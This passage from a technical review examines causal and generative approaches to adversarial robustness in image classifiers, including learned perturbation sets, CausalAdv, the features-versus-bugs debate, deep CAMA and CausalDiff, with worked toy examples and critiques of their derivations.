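The radius ρ limits the code rather than the pixels, so a small ρ can still allow a large change of pixels.

Wong and Kolter prove two properties. The first, which they call the necessary subset property, is that S(x) contains a close approximation of the real x̃. Let D be the average squared reconstruction error for the pair, and let K be twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution departs from another) between the encoder's distribution and the prior's. For any α between 0 and 1, some image in S(x) lies within squared distance D/(1 − α) of x̃, provided that

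ρ ≥ Br + √K.

Here r is the radius of a ball that holds a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution, and B is a constant that approaches 1 as K shrinks. The proof first shows that if the error averages D over the encoder's codes, the ball that holds a share 1 − α of them contains at least one code with error at most D/(1 − α). It then uses the triangle inequality to bound the distance from that code to the prior's mean.

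The second, sufficient likelihood, concerns the average image in the set. The average squared error over codes drawn from the prior within radius r is at most DH/(1 − α), where H grows exponentially with the divergence and with r. The divergence was about 69 for a set of image corruptions, which makes the bound far too loose to indicate quality. The measured errors are more informative, at 0.005 per pixel for the best image in the set and 0.029 for the average one.

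The theorems also cover the limit in which D and K both go to zero, but there is nothing to learn in that limit. If K is zero, the code carries no information about which change took place, so perfect reconstruction is possible only if x alone determines x̃. It does not when the same photograph can be changed to show several kinds of weather, so a useful model then needs K above zero.

Neither theorem rules out bad images in S(x). Wong and Kolter give the example of an error function with a spike of height a and width 2/a². As a grows, the average error tends to zero while the maximum tends to infinity. An attacker who searches the set for the largest loss may well find such a spike. At the full radius of a set learned from lighting changes, the attacked scenes began to show dark shadows that hid the objects. The theorems do not address whether the original label still applies to such an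 image.

For the corruption set, Wong and Kolter trained on twelve corruptions of CIFAR-10, including blur, fog and JPEG compression, and ran PGD on the code instead of the pixels. At the median radius of 3.9, robust accuracy was 17.8% after standard training, 37.2% after training on the corrupted images, 50.7% after training against ordinary norm-bounded attacks, and 66.1% after adversarial training on the learned set. Wong and Kolter expected the last network to do best, since only it had trained on the set used in the test.

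They also adapted randomised smoothing, a method that certifies a prediction by majority vote. The procedure draws 10,000 noisy codes, classifies the 10,000 generated images, and computes a lower confidence bound p on the share of votes for the winning label. If p exceeds one half, the vote cannot change for any shift of the code shorter than

(standard deviation of the noise) × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The certificate is wrong for an image with a probability of at most 0.1%. With the strongest noise, it covered 39.4% of test images at radius 3.9 and none at 10.2, the 75th percentile of the corruptions, where all 10,000 votes would have had to agree.

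The certificate applies to images that the decoder can produce. A real foggy photograph is only near one of them, so the certificate does not cover it unless the classifier also tolerates the difference. The vote also takes place around the shifted code, with the clean image x available to the decoder, and a deployed system that receives only the altered image has neither.

Later work replaces the vote with formal verification. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) joins the generator to the classifier and tries to prove that every image in S(x) receives the correct label. Robey, whose thesis includes this method, restates Wong and Kolter's first theorem as covering any pair from the real shift, but the original proof covers a pair only if its reconstruction error and divergence meet the thresholds. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks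 Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included a benchmark of this kind, in which a generator that shears handwritten digits is attached to an MNIST classifier.

### What the graph adds to a generator

A conditional generator provides most of what is needed to define the adversarial distribution. If we sample a natural pair (x, y), generate x̃ from x, and attach y, we get a joint distribution of perturbed images and labels. The perturbed image keeps the label of x because the procedure copies it, as in the CausalAdv graph.

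The graph adds that a new attack changes only the mechanism of E, while the distribution P(x, y) and the rule x̃ = x + E stay the same. In the two-pixel example, someone who knows that x = y(1, 0.2) can compute the adversarial distribution of any new classifier without seeing an attacked image. A generator fitted to pairs from the attack on (1, 8) does not show which part of its output came from the images and which from the weights.

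Adversarial training has always relied on the same assumption, since its formula averages over fixed natural pairs and varies only E. The graph makes the assumption explicit, so it is easier to see when it fails. For instance, an attacker who also chooses which images to submit, such as only stop signs photographed at night, changes the distributions of C and S and therefore P(x, y). No generator of perturbations accounts for that change.

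Learned perturbation sets depend on a different kind of causal assumption, about how the training data were produced. A program applied every corruption to every CIFAR-10 image, and photographers shot each scene in the lighting dataset under 25 different lights. In both cases someone set the change without regard to the image's content, which amounts to an intervention. If the pairs had come from ordinary photographs, with fog mostly on motorways, the autoencoder would have learned that association as well, and the set for a motorway picture would contain more fog than the set for a kitchen.

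The first sum in the calculation of P_θ(X̃, Y) removes the latent variables C and S, because the attack takes X as its input rather than content and style separately. Any other model of natural images with the same P(x, y) therefore gives the same adversarial distribution. Content and style matter only for the further claim that classifiers err under attack because they rely on style.

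## The argument that classifiers fail by relying on style

Zhang and colleagues base that claim on the part of the CausalAdv graph that precedes the attack. Their argument runs as follows:

- Content C and style S are independent.
- Only content causes the label Y.
- The image X is a collider, so Y and S become dependent given X, through the path S → X ← C → Y.
- Networks fit this dependence during training.
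- An attack alters the dependence, and the network errs because it still relies on the old one.

They call the association between label and style spurious, because neither causes the other, and conclude that adversarial vulnerability comes from networks focusing too much on this association. They assume that C and S are independent and that there is no arrow from S to Y. The other steps should follow from these assumptions, and small examples are enough to check whether they do.

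### When style helps to predict the label

Let content C and style S be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, let the label be Y = C, and let the image be a single number, X = C + S. If X is 0 or 2, the image determines both C and S. If X = 1, one of them is 1 and the other is 0, but the image does not show which, so each label has probability one half. Knowing the style then determines the label, since S = 0 implies Y = 1 and S = 1 implies Y = 0.

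Now let the image be the pair X = (C, S). The arrows are the same and X is still a collider, but anyone who sees the image already knows C, so learning S adds nothing.

A collider therefore allows Y and S to be dependent given X but does not guarantee it. Given X, S cannot add more information about Y than the uncertainty that remains, so I(Y; S | X) ≤ H(Y | X). If a photograph plainly shows a cat, no uncertainty remains, and P(Y|X, s) equals P(Y|X) for every style s that could have produced the photograph. The dependence exists only for images whose content is ambiguous, like the stroke that could be a leaning 1 or an upright 7.

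A network cannot use the dependence even there. It receives only X, so it must give the same answer whenever X = 1, whatever the style was. It also cannot predict the label from style alone. If Y depends only on C, and C is independent of S, then Y and S are independent unless we condition on the image. A network that recovered the style coin perfectly and ignored content would be right half the time. Zhang and colleagues say that networks can do well on the training set by fitting the association between Y and S "even though the genuine content information is dropped". In their graph, a network could do that only by memorising chance associations in the training set. The slant-reading classifier in the Morpho-MNIST example reached 71% because the slant there depended on the digit, which this graph rules out.

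The argument works better if the collider is only part of the image. If the image has two pixels, X₁ = C + S and X₂ = S, the first alone leaves the content in doubt half the time, so a classifier that uses only that pixel is right on 75% of images. A classifier that uses both pixels can subtract the style and is always right. It relies on style, and an attacker can exploit that by tampering with the second pixel. But it uses style to work out the content, much as a reader allows for slanted handwriting, and it would be less accurate without that information.

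### What an attack changes

To locate the effect of an attack, Zhang and colleagues average over the possible styles, which they assume to be discrete:

P(Y|X) = Σ_s P(s|X) P(Y|X, s)

P_θ(Y|X̃) = Σ_s P_θ(s|X̃) P_θ(Y|X̃, s)

The two sums can differ because the style inferred from the pixels changes or because the label depends differently on pixels and style together. Zhang and colleagues discount the first possibility, since an imperceptible perturbation is unlikely to change an image's style drastically. They conclude that the attack works by making P_θ(Y|X̃, s) very different from P(Y|X, s).

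The size of the perturbation is an equally good reason to doubt that conclusion. A person who saw the attacked image and knew its style would give it the same label as before.

Suppose that any two images with different labels differ by more than 2ε in at least one pixel. An attacked image stays within ε of its original, so it cannot also be within ε of an image from another class. Its pixels therefore determine the true label, as they did for the images y(1, 0.2) above, and P_θ(Y|X̃) gives that label probability 1. P_θ(Y|X̃, s) must also give it probability 1 for every style s that could have produced the image, because an average of probabilities equals 1 only if each of them does. The attack changes the classifier's output, but label and style are independent given the pixels both before and after it.

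The four images that two coins can produce under X₁ = C + S and X₂ = S show how this happens. The images (0, 0) and (1, 1) have label 0, and (1, 0) and (2, 1) have label 1. Images with different labels differ by at least 1 in some pixel, so the condition holds for any ε below 0.5. The linear classifier with the widest margin computes X₁ − X₂, which equals C, and predicts label 1 if the result is above 0.5. An attacker with ε = 0.4 can change (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.4), which lowers the score from 1 to 0.2 and makes the prediction wrong. If pixel values may be negative, the same kind of attack works on all four images. A rule that finds the nearest of the four originals, measured by the largest pixel difference, and copies its label would classify every attacked image correctly. So a classifier can compute content exactly on every natural image and still fail under attack, because its decision boundary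 is too close to those images.

Whether real photographs meet the 2ε condition depends on the dataset and on ε. If images from two classes are less than 2ε apart, some attacked images could have come from either class, and P_θ(Y|X̃) depends on the attacker's choices. No classifier can then be right on every attacked image.

### Useful features that break easily

Zhang and colleagues cite one experiment from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) as evidence that networks fit spurious correlations. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image X into a number, shifted so that its average is zero. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(X) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. The paper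 calls useful features that fail this second test non-robust.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a different class, chosen by a fixed rule, and then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, every label in the new training set looks wrong. A new network trained only on these images classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training. When the target classes were chosen at random instead, accuracy was 63.3%. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also predict labels in unmodified images.

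Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, and some of these patterns seem fragile only because of human ideas about which images look alike. Zhang and colleagues reply that adversarial examples are a model phenomenon. They argue that the non-robust features are style, which predicts the label through the collider, and that the problem is the network's failure to extract content.

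This argument contradicts its own causal graph. In that graph, a function of style alone is independent of the label, so the average of y · f(S) is the product of the two averages, which is zero, and the function cannot be a useful feature. Whatever the second network learned from the perturbations must therefore carry information about content, as the texture of fur does about cats. On this reading, the network extracts content through patterns that an attacker can easily change, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues claim. Style can predict the label only if C and S are dependent, either through an arrow between them or through a hidden confounder, as some other causal accounts assume.

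Attacks that use no predictive feature support the reply better. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs perturbations that push one network towards a wrong class while ten other networks, trained the same way from different random starts, still classify the image correctly. These perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment, the new network classified 23.7% of ordinary test images correctly after training on PGD images, but only 2.5% after training on Nakkiran's images.

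Nakkiran also constructed a task in which no feature that helps predict the label is vulnerable to small perturbations. Each image is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can tell black from white under any perturbation up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through 10,000 such images, but after training until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, it misclassified almost every test image under perturbations of 0.01.

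In this example the classes are far more than 2ε apart, and the pixel noise, which is pure style, does not predict which labels are wrong. The network still used the noise to memorise the wrong labels in its training set. So a network can fail by relying on style, but the correlation it relied on here arose by chance in 10,000 samples, not from the collider.

The original team accepted these results in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), but denied having claimed that all adversarial examples are features or that the dataset alone is to blame. They argued that fixing a model's bugs will not remove the useful features that an attacker can flip. They also answered Goh (2019), who showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that robust features could explain at least 23.5% accuracy, out of 88%, in the random-label experiment. Suppose that a feature is +1 for cats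 and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out uncorrelated with the assigned label, so a shift of 0.1 towards that label makes it slightly predictive. With a fixed rule for relabelling, the feature still strongly indicates the old class, and the shift is too small to reverse this. The 43.7% result, which comes from the fixed rule, is therefore the stronger evidence.

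Which kind of attack is more common depends on ε. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) took four networks with the same design as the victim but different random starts, and compared their outputs on an image before and after the attack. If the outputs hardly change, the perturbation exploits a quirk of the victim. On CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs, many weak attacks were of this kind, while stronger ones mostly changed features that all the networks used. Adversarial training protected against both kinds, especially those that exploit quirks. The method assumes that networks from different random starts learn the same features, and they concede that this may not hold for some architectures and datasets.

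Some evidence also supports Zhang and colleagues' assumption that non-robust features are shortcuts. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images containing only robust or only non-robust features, using ordinary labelled training and three methods that learn without labels. They then divided each network's accuracy by that of a network trained on the original images. For CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust ones. However, they extracted both kinds of feature from networks trained with labels, which may favour patterns useful for little besides predicting labels. A pattern can also be a real effect of content even if it is a poor basis for learning without labels.

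If non-robust features predict the label only on average, they should sometimes mislead a network on ordinary photographs. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they do. On 4.3% of 50,000 ImageNet test photographs, a standard ResNet-50 was wrong and an adversarially trained one was right, while the reverse was true of 10%. Removing fine detail from the images in the 4.3% group let the standard network classify 31.8% of them correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the group contains only images that the network got wrong, so any change could only raise its accuracy. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the group, but others replaced them, so its size hardly changed. Images close to a decision boundary would behave in the same way.

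One recent explanation of adversarial examples doesn't depend on style or on correlations in the data. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of image space, while the natural images of a class extend in about 10. A set that extends in so many dimensions passes close to every image, so every image is near a wrong class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy. But Salvatore and colleagues sampled each set by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network was confident. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny adjustment, so the samples remain spread out in almost every direction,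 like the noise they started from. The measured dimension may therefore partly reflect the fragility it is meant to explain.

The other explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, changed the amount of superposition in toy models and found that this controlled robustness. They also found that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. For ResNet-18 they report only this second effect, so their evidence that superposition causes the errors comes from the toy models. They also write that researchers have not agreed on the mechanism behind adversarial examples.

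### From the argument to a training objective

Zhang and colleagues turn their argument into a requirement that the label should depend on pixels and style in the same way before and after an attack. They look for the θ that minimises

d(P(Y|X), P_θ(Y|X̃)) + λ · E_s d(P(Y|X, s), P_θ(Y|X̃, s)),

where d is a distance between distributions, E_s an average over styles, and λ the weight of the style term.

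In practice they compare each distribution with the network's own prediction, written Q_θ. If d is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, the triangle inequality gives

d(P(Y|X), P_θ(Y|X̃)) ≤ d(P_θ(Y|X̃), Q_θ(Y|X̃)) + d(P(Y|X), Q_θ(Y|X)).

This holds if X and X̃ stand for the same array of pixels, once as a natural image and once as an attacked one. If X̃ is instead the attacked copy of X, the right-hand side is missing a term: the distance between the network's outputs for the two images. An attacker tries to increase this distance.

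Pinsker's inequality bounds each distance by √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the same two distributions. Zhang and colleagues use KL itself instead of √(KL/2). KL is no longer an upper bound when it is below one half, but the two versions differed by at most 1.5 percentage points in accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The average divergence equals the usual classification loss, cross-entropy (CE), minus the uncertainty about the label that remains given the pixels. For natural images this uncertainty does not depend on θ, so omitting it does not affect training. For attacked images it may depend on θ, unless the classes are more than 2ε apart, which makes it zero. The derivation is therefore safest when the classes are that far apart, but then the label no longer depends on style given the pixels, so the style term has nothing to align.

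The same steps applied to the style term complete the objective, which is the average over natural pairs (X, Y) of

CE(h(X + E_adv; θ), Y) + γ · CE(h(X; θ), Y) + λ · [CE(ḡ(μ(X + E_adv)), Y) + β · CE(ḡ(μ(X)), Y)].

Here γ and β are weights, and ḡ is a second classifier that shares most of the network and predicts the label from an estimate of style. An image could have infinitely many styles, so Zhang and colleagues assume that the style vector follows a normal distribution with mean μ(X) and the same variance σ² in every direction. If the second classifier is linear, with a weight vector w_j for each class j, the expected loss for the correct class y has a simple bound:

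E[loss] ≤ log Σ_j exp( (w_j − w_y)·μ + (σ²/2) ‖w_j − w_y‖² ).

The proof applies Jensen's inequality (the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average), then the formula for the average of the exponential of a normal variable. The resulting bound requires one evaluation at the mean instead of an average over all styles. It adds (σ²/2)‖w_j − w_y‖² to the score of each wrong class, so the correct class has to win by a margin. For two classes whose weight vectors are 2 apart, with σ = 1 and a lead of 3 for the correct class, the loss at the mean is 0.05, the exact average over styles is about 0.18, and the bound is 0.31.

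To estimate μ(X), the method takes the part of the network's internal representation that is uncorrelated with the label scores, since content and style are independent in the graph. If the representation is normally distributed, uncorrelated also means independent. If the label scores also determine the label, a style vector independent of them contains no information about the label. The second classifier can therefore learn something useful from the vector only to the extent that these assumptions fail. The objective also doesn't ensure that the vector is the image's true style.

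With λ = 0 and γ = 0, only the first term remains, which is the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues. Adding the style terms while keeping γ at zero gives CausalAdv-M. CausalAdv-T adds them to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also penalises the network when its predictions for an image and its attacked copy differ. Neither Mądry and colleagues' method nor TRADES uses a causal graph, so only comparing λ = 0 with λ > 0 can show whether the causal part of the objective contributes anything.

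## Classifiers that infer the perturbation as a hidden variable

CausalAdv keeps an ordinary classifier and changes its training objective. Other researchers have replaced the classifier with a model of how a label and some hidden causes produce an image, which they use to infer the label that best explains a given image. If one of the hidden causes stands for the perturbation, the classifier can estimate it and account for it when choosing the label.

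### Generative classifiers

An ordinary, discriminative classifier computes p(y|x), the probability of each label, straight from the pixels. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the distribution of images that carry a given label, and inverts it with Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x).

The oldest example, naive Bayes, treats the pixels as independent of one another once the label is known, which is hopeless for photographs. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, used a neural network that produces the image from the label and a hidden code z. To find p(x, y) exactly, one would have to average over every code that could have produced x. They estimate it by importance sampling. An encoder network q proposes K codes that fit the image, and each code's contribution is divided by the probability with which the encoder proposed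 it:

p(x, y) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ p(x, zₖ, y) / q(zₖ | x, y).

The label with the highest estimate wins. Their experiments used K = 10.

These classifiers may be robust because the score for "dog" is the log probability that the model would generate the image together with the label "dog". A cat picture with a faint perturbation still looks nothing like the dogs in the training data, so a good model should give "dog" a low score. This assumes that adversarial images lie far from natural images of the wrong class, which is a conjecture. On MNIST and on a two-class subset of CIFAR-10 (airplanes and frogs), Li, Bradshaw and Sharma found generative classifiers more robust than discriminative ones. They also used the scores to reject suspicious images from an attacker who did not know about the detector. On all ten classes of CIFAR-10, their fully generative classifiers correctly labeled fewer than half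 of the unmodified images.

### Deep CAMA

Deep CAMA adds the manipulation variable M to such a classifier. It factorises the joint distribution as p(y) p(z) p(m) p(x | y, z, m), so M is independent of the label.

Inferring M can correct a wrong label, as a two-pixel example shows. Suppose one pixel lies on an object and the other on the background. The object pixel has brightness y + m and the background pixel m, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and m is the brightness of a lamp. Both pixels also carry a little noise of equal size. In every training image m is 0, so the images are close to (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A test image taken with a bright lamp is (2, 3). A model that holds m at 0 finds a squared distance of 10 to label +1 and 18 to label −1, so it picks +1. If m may vary, label −1 fits exactly with m = 3, while the best fit for label +1, with m = 2, leaves a squared error of 2. The model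 then picks −1, which is correct.

The same freedom weakens the classifier against norm-bounded attacks. If all lamp settings are equally plausible, the model's decision depends only on the difference between the two pixels. An attacker can then move (−1, 0) across the decision boundary with any ε above 0.5 by raising the first pixel and lowering the second. The model that holds m at 0 uses only the first pixel, so it withstands any ε up to 1.

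For training on clean images, Zhang, Zhang and Li set m = 0 and maximise a lower bound on the log probability of each image and its label:

log p(x, y | do(m=0)) ≥ E_q[log p(x | y, z, m=0)] + log p(y) − KL(q(z | x, y, m=0) ‖ p(z)).

E_q is an average over codes from the encoder. The first term is larger when the generator can rebuild the image from these codes, and the last keeps the codes close to the prior distribution p(z). This is the usual training objective of a variational autoencoder (VAE). If the training set also includes manipulated images, the method infers their m with a further network, q(m|x), and adds a corresponding bound. Training requires knowing which images are clean, but not what happened to the others.

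The network q(m|x) does not receive the label. This is a simplification, because the image is a collider, so M and Y are dependent given the image. In the lamp example, the image (2, 3) suggests m = 3 if y = −1 but m = 2 if y = +1. Zhang, Zhang and Li acknowledge that their graph does not imply that M and Y are independent given the image.

To classify an image, deep CAMA draws one m from q(m|x). For each possible label, it then draws K codes and computes the importance-sampling estimate. All labels share the same m, so the factors p(m) and q(m|x) cancel when the method compares the labels.

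When training uses only clean images, the bound above does not contain q(m|x), and the generator never receives any m except 0. On MNIST, the network that infers m shares no layers with the rest, so it still has its random initial weights at test time. The generator cannot learn how other values of m change an image, just as one cannot learn the effect of lamps from the photographs (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Any benefit from M must therefore come from manipulated images, either in training or at test time.

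### Fine-tuning at test time

Deep CAMA can learn from test images without labels. For such an image it maximises a bound on log p(x), obtained by adding up the bounds for all possible labels:

log p(x) ≥ log Σ_c exp( bound on log p(x, y_c) ).

The full objective is a weighted average of this quantity over the test images and the labelled bound over the training images. Optimizing it updates only the network q(m|x) and the generator's layers that process m before it is combined with the other causes. The layers that process y and z, and those that merge everything into an image, stay fixed. The causal justification is that a manipulation gives M a new value or a new effect but does not change how the digit and the handwriting shape the image.

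Zhang, Zhang and Li trained on unmodified MNIST digits and tested on shifted ones. Before fine-tuning, deep CAMA was only slightly more accurate than an ordinary network on vertical shifts, as one would expect if M had learned nothing yet. It was clearly more accurate after fine-tuning on half of the shifted test images, and 1% of them (100 digits) was already enough. Fine-tuning on horizontal shifts did not reduce accuracy on vertical ones. They say they do not claim that deep CAMA is better than ordinary networks on new shifts before fine-tuning.

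When the training set included shifted digits, the model could reconstruct a shifted digit with m set to 0, which moved the digit to the centre and preserved its identity. This is good evidence that M had come to represent the shift. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper in 2020, suspected that an ordinary network trained on both kinds of shift would also handle them. Zhang, Zhang and Li reply that nobody can train on every manipulation in advance.

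Deep CAMA also kept more accuracy than the ordinary network under FGSM and PGD. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the attacked digits by a further 20% to 40% without lowering accuracy on clean ones. The fine-tuning used all the attacked images, so PGD must have computed its perturbations against the old parameters. Running PGD again on the fine-tuned network would be a harder test. On the airplane and frog photographs, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 5% to 8%, but it failed against PGD at ε = 0.2.

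### Measurements with a right and a wrong graph

Deep CAMA has a second version for tables of measurements, where the researcher can observe the causes of the label, its effects and its co-parents. It predicts the label from

p(y | all variables) ∝ p(y | causes) · p(effects | y, co-parents).

As in the later work of Cai and colleagues, shifting the co-parents changes neither factor, so the shift does not affect a model that has learned both perfectly.

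No real dataset came with a fully known causal graph, so Zhang, Zhang and Li generated 1,000 cases with five possible labels, ten effects and five co-parents, and trained on 450 of them. When they shifted the co-parents, an ordinary network's accuracy dropped sharply, while deep CAMA's hardly changed. Deep CAMA was also more robust to direct shifts of the effects, and fine-tuning improved it further.

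They then gave the model a wrong graph that listed some effects as co-parents. Such a model treats those variables as independent of the label, so it discards what they reveal about it, and it fits the wrong equation to the remaining effects. Accuracy fell as the number of errors grew, but with mild errors it stayed above the ordinary network's. In a harsher test they swapped effects with co-parents, which did little damage for one pair but made the model much less robust for several. These experiments give the strongest evidence that the structure of deep CAMA matters, although the data came from a simulation that matched the model's assumptions.

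### CausalDiff

*CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaced the VAE with a diffusion model, which generates much better images. In training, a network learns to predict random noise of varying strength added to an image. The network's average prediction error on an image also measures how unusual the image is, because the negative error, plus a constant, is a lower bound on the image's log probability.

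CausalDiff uses the graph C → X ← S with C → Y, where C is content and S is style, and has no variable for the perturbation. An encoder estimates C and S from the image, and the noise predictor uses both. Each of its layers multiplies its output by a factor computed from S and adds a term computed from C. Zhang, Chen and colleagues reason that adding a term can change what the layer represents, while scaling acts more like a change of style.

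The training objective uses mutual information I(A; B), the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It maximises

I(X; C, S) + I(Y; C) − I(C; S) − λ I(X; C, S).

The first term rewards C and S for describing the image, the second rewards C for predicting the label, and the third penalizes overlap between C and S. The last is an information bottleneck, which limits how much detail C and S may keep. The first and last terms contain the same quantity, but they can't be combined directly because that quantity cannot be computed for images. The method replaces the first term with a lower bound based on the diffusion model's prediction error, and the last with an upper bound, a KL divergence from a fixed prior.

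Zhang, Chen and colleagues derive the objective from I(X, Y; C, S), the information that the two latent variables carry about the image and label together. Their derivation contains −I(C; S) because it uses p(c)p(s) in one place and the joint distribution p(c, s) in another. The term is zero if C and S are independent, as in the graph, and the correct expansion does not contain it if they are dependent. It is better understood as a penalty that pushes the encoder towards the independence the graph assumes. Adding it is reasonable, and it raised robust accuracy by about four percentage points in one CIFAR-10 test, but giving it too much weight made the diffusion model collapse.

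Classifying an image takes three steps:

1. Purify. The method adjusts the pixels in five steps so that the diffusion model, run without C and S, predicts added noise more accurately. It uses only weak noise, since strong noise would drown out the perturbation.
2. Infer C and S. Starting from the encoder's estimates, ten further steps adjust C and S until the conditional diffusion model explains the purified image as well as possible.
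3. Classify. A small classifier reads the label from C and ignores S.

S is meant to capture whatever remains of the perturbation after purification. But S represents only the natural variation in the training images, such as the colour of a horse's coat, and no term in the objective trains it to absorb an attacker's changes. Deep CAMA's M has the same limitation before fine-tuning. The procedure is also slow, taking about five seconds per image, mostly on the second step, whereas a large ordinary classifier takes 0.011 seconds on the same graphics card.

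### The toy study

Zhang, Chen and colleagues first tried the idea on artificial data. For each of 2,000 samples, they drew eight content numbers and eight style numbers from normal distributions and multiplied all sixteen by a random matrix to get x. They set the label according to whether a weighted sum of the content numbers was above the median.

An ordinary network had the highest accuracy on clean samples, but a 100-step PGD attack reduced it to 0% at ε = 1.2. A model that generated both x and the label from a single hidden vector was still 61.4% accurate at ε = 6.4. Using separate vectors for content and style raised this to at least 71.8%, so most of the gain over the ordinary network did not depend on the separation.

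The size of ε makes these percentages hard to interpret. Every sample has an equally likely mirror image on the other side of the label boundary. If an attacker can move both to their midpoint, a classifier must give that point one label and so get at least one of the two wrong. If the entries of the matrix are standard normal draws, an ε of 6.4 allows this for more than nine pairs in ten, so no classifier could have an accuracy under attack above about 55%. The measured 71.8% would then mean that PGD had missed some successful attacks. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues say only that the matrix is randomly initialised, and the problem would disappear if its entries were much larger.

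### Hybrids and later work

Zhao and colleagues added features from a pre-trained network to deep CAMA to improve its low accuracy on photographs. Their model was far more accurate than deep CAMA on clean CIFAR-10 images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, its clean accuracy was 47% with a shallow feature extractor and 69% with a deep one. In their CIFAR tests, however, the shallow extractors gave more robustness.

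Their M has the same problem as deep CAMA's. They train only on clean data with m = 0, and their objective has no term for the network that infers M. Yet at test time they draw m from that network, with no fine-tuning step. Unless the published objective leaves something out, M cannot have learned to represent perturbations, so the robustness must come from elsewhere in the model.

They attribute it to better interpretability, but two of their measures of interpretability are the size of the perturbation and the number of attack steps needed to fool a model, so they partly define interpretability by robustness. Their third measure is the loss of accuracy after removing the pixels that seem most important and retraining the network. On that measure, deep CAMA scored lowest of all seven models, below two discriminative networks that were less robust than the generative baselines.

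Later work has mostly dropped the causal part and kept the generator. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) builds its classifier from another kind of image generator, and *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains small classifiers on the internal features of a frozen diffusion model. These small classifiers gain some robustness with little compute but are less robust than the best adversarially trained networks. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses diffusion models only during training, to avoid running them on every test image. It also notes that purification relies on randomness, which attackers who adapt to the defence have exploited. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes earlier tests showing that the gains from diffusion models had been overestimated.

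Two other recent papers bear on CausalDiff's separation of content from style. *Can Diffusion Models Disentangle?* (2025) proves that a diffusion model can separate two latent variables under stated conditions if its objective includes an information penalty. In *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that models trained mainly to generate images often leave style and content entangled, and they add a contrastive term to the training objective to separate them. Both results suggest that CausalDiff needs something like its −I(C; S) penalty, regardless of whether the derivation of that penalty is sound.

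### The objection that the causal part is decorative

NeurIPS accepted deep CAMA with a meta-review that called its causal aspect "somewhat decorative". The meta-reviewer argued that all the causal notions could be removed, since do-calculus on such a simple model is ordinary conditioning, and that the authors never use the model for a true intervention or a counterfactual. Without the causal notions, the model is a VAE with factorised latent variables.

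The point about do-calculus is correct. Conditioning and intervening give different results only for a variable that has causes, like the slant in the Morpho-MNIST example. Deep CAMA's graph has no arrow into M, so the two give the same result for M, and replacing do(m=0) with m=0 would not change the training code. The causal vocabulary does justify leaving out the arrow from Y to M, but one could also assume that M and Y are independent at test time.

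Without the causal account, fine-tuning would also remain possible, as a rule that some weights may change and others may not. But the causal account, unlike a plain VAE, predicts that updating only the parts that depend on M should work better than updating everything. In the authors' rebuttal, two simpler models with hidden codes nearly matched deep CAMA on vertical shifts but did much worse under PGD. A reviewer asked for a related comparison, with these models fine-tuned in the same way, which would show whether the split between Z and M matters.

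Both rival models were discriminative, so the PGD result could come from using a generative classifier rather than from M. The meta-reviewer also suggested that the method's low accuracy on clean images makes it look robust, and that averaging over sampled codes smooths the predictions. Low accuracy cannot explain the MNIST results, where generative classifiers of this type exceed 98% on clean digits, but it remains a concern for photographs. In response to the point about averaging, Zhang, Zhang and Li cite the earlier finding of Li, Bradshaw and Sharma that generative classifiers also beat Bayesian neural networks, which average too. This answers the objection, but it attributes the robustness to the generative model rather than the causal graph.

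The objection is weakest against the version for measurements. The factorisation alone could come from any probabilistic model with the same arrows, but the claim that p(effects | y, co-parents) stays the same when someone shifts the co-parents is about interventions. The experiments with wrong graphs also show that each variable's place in the graph matters.

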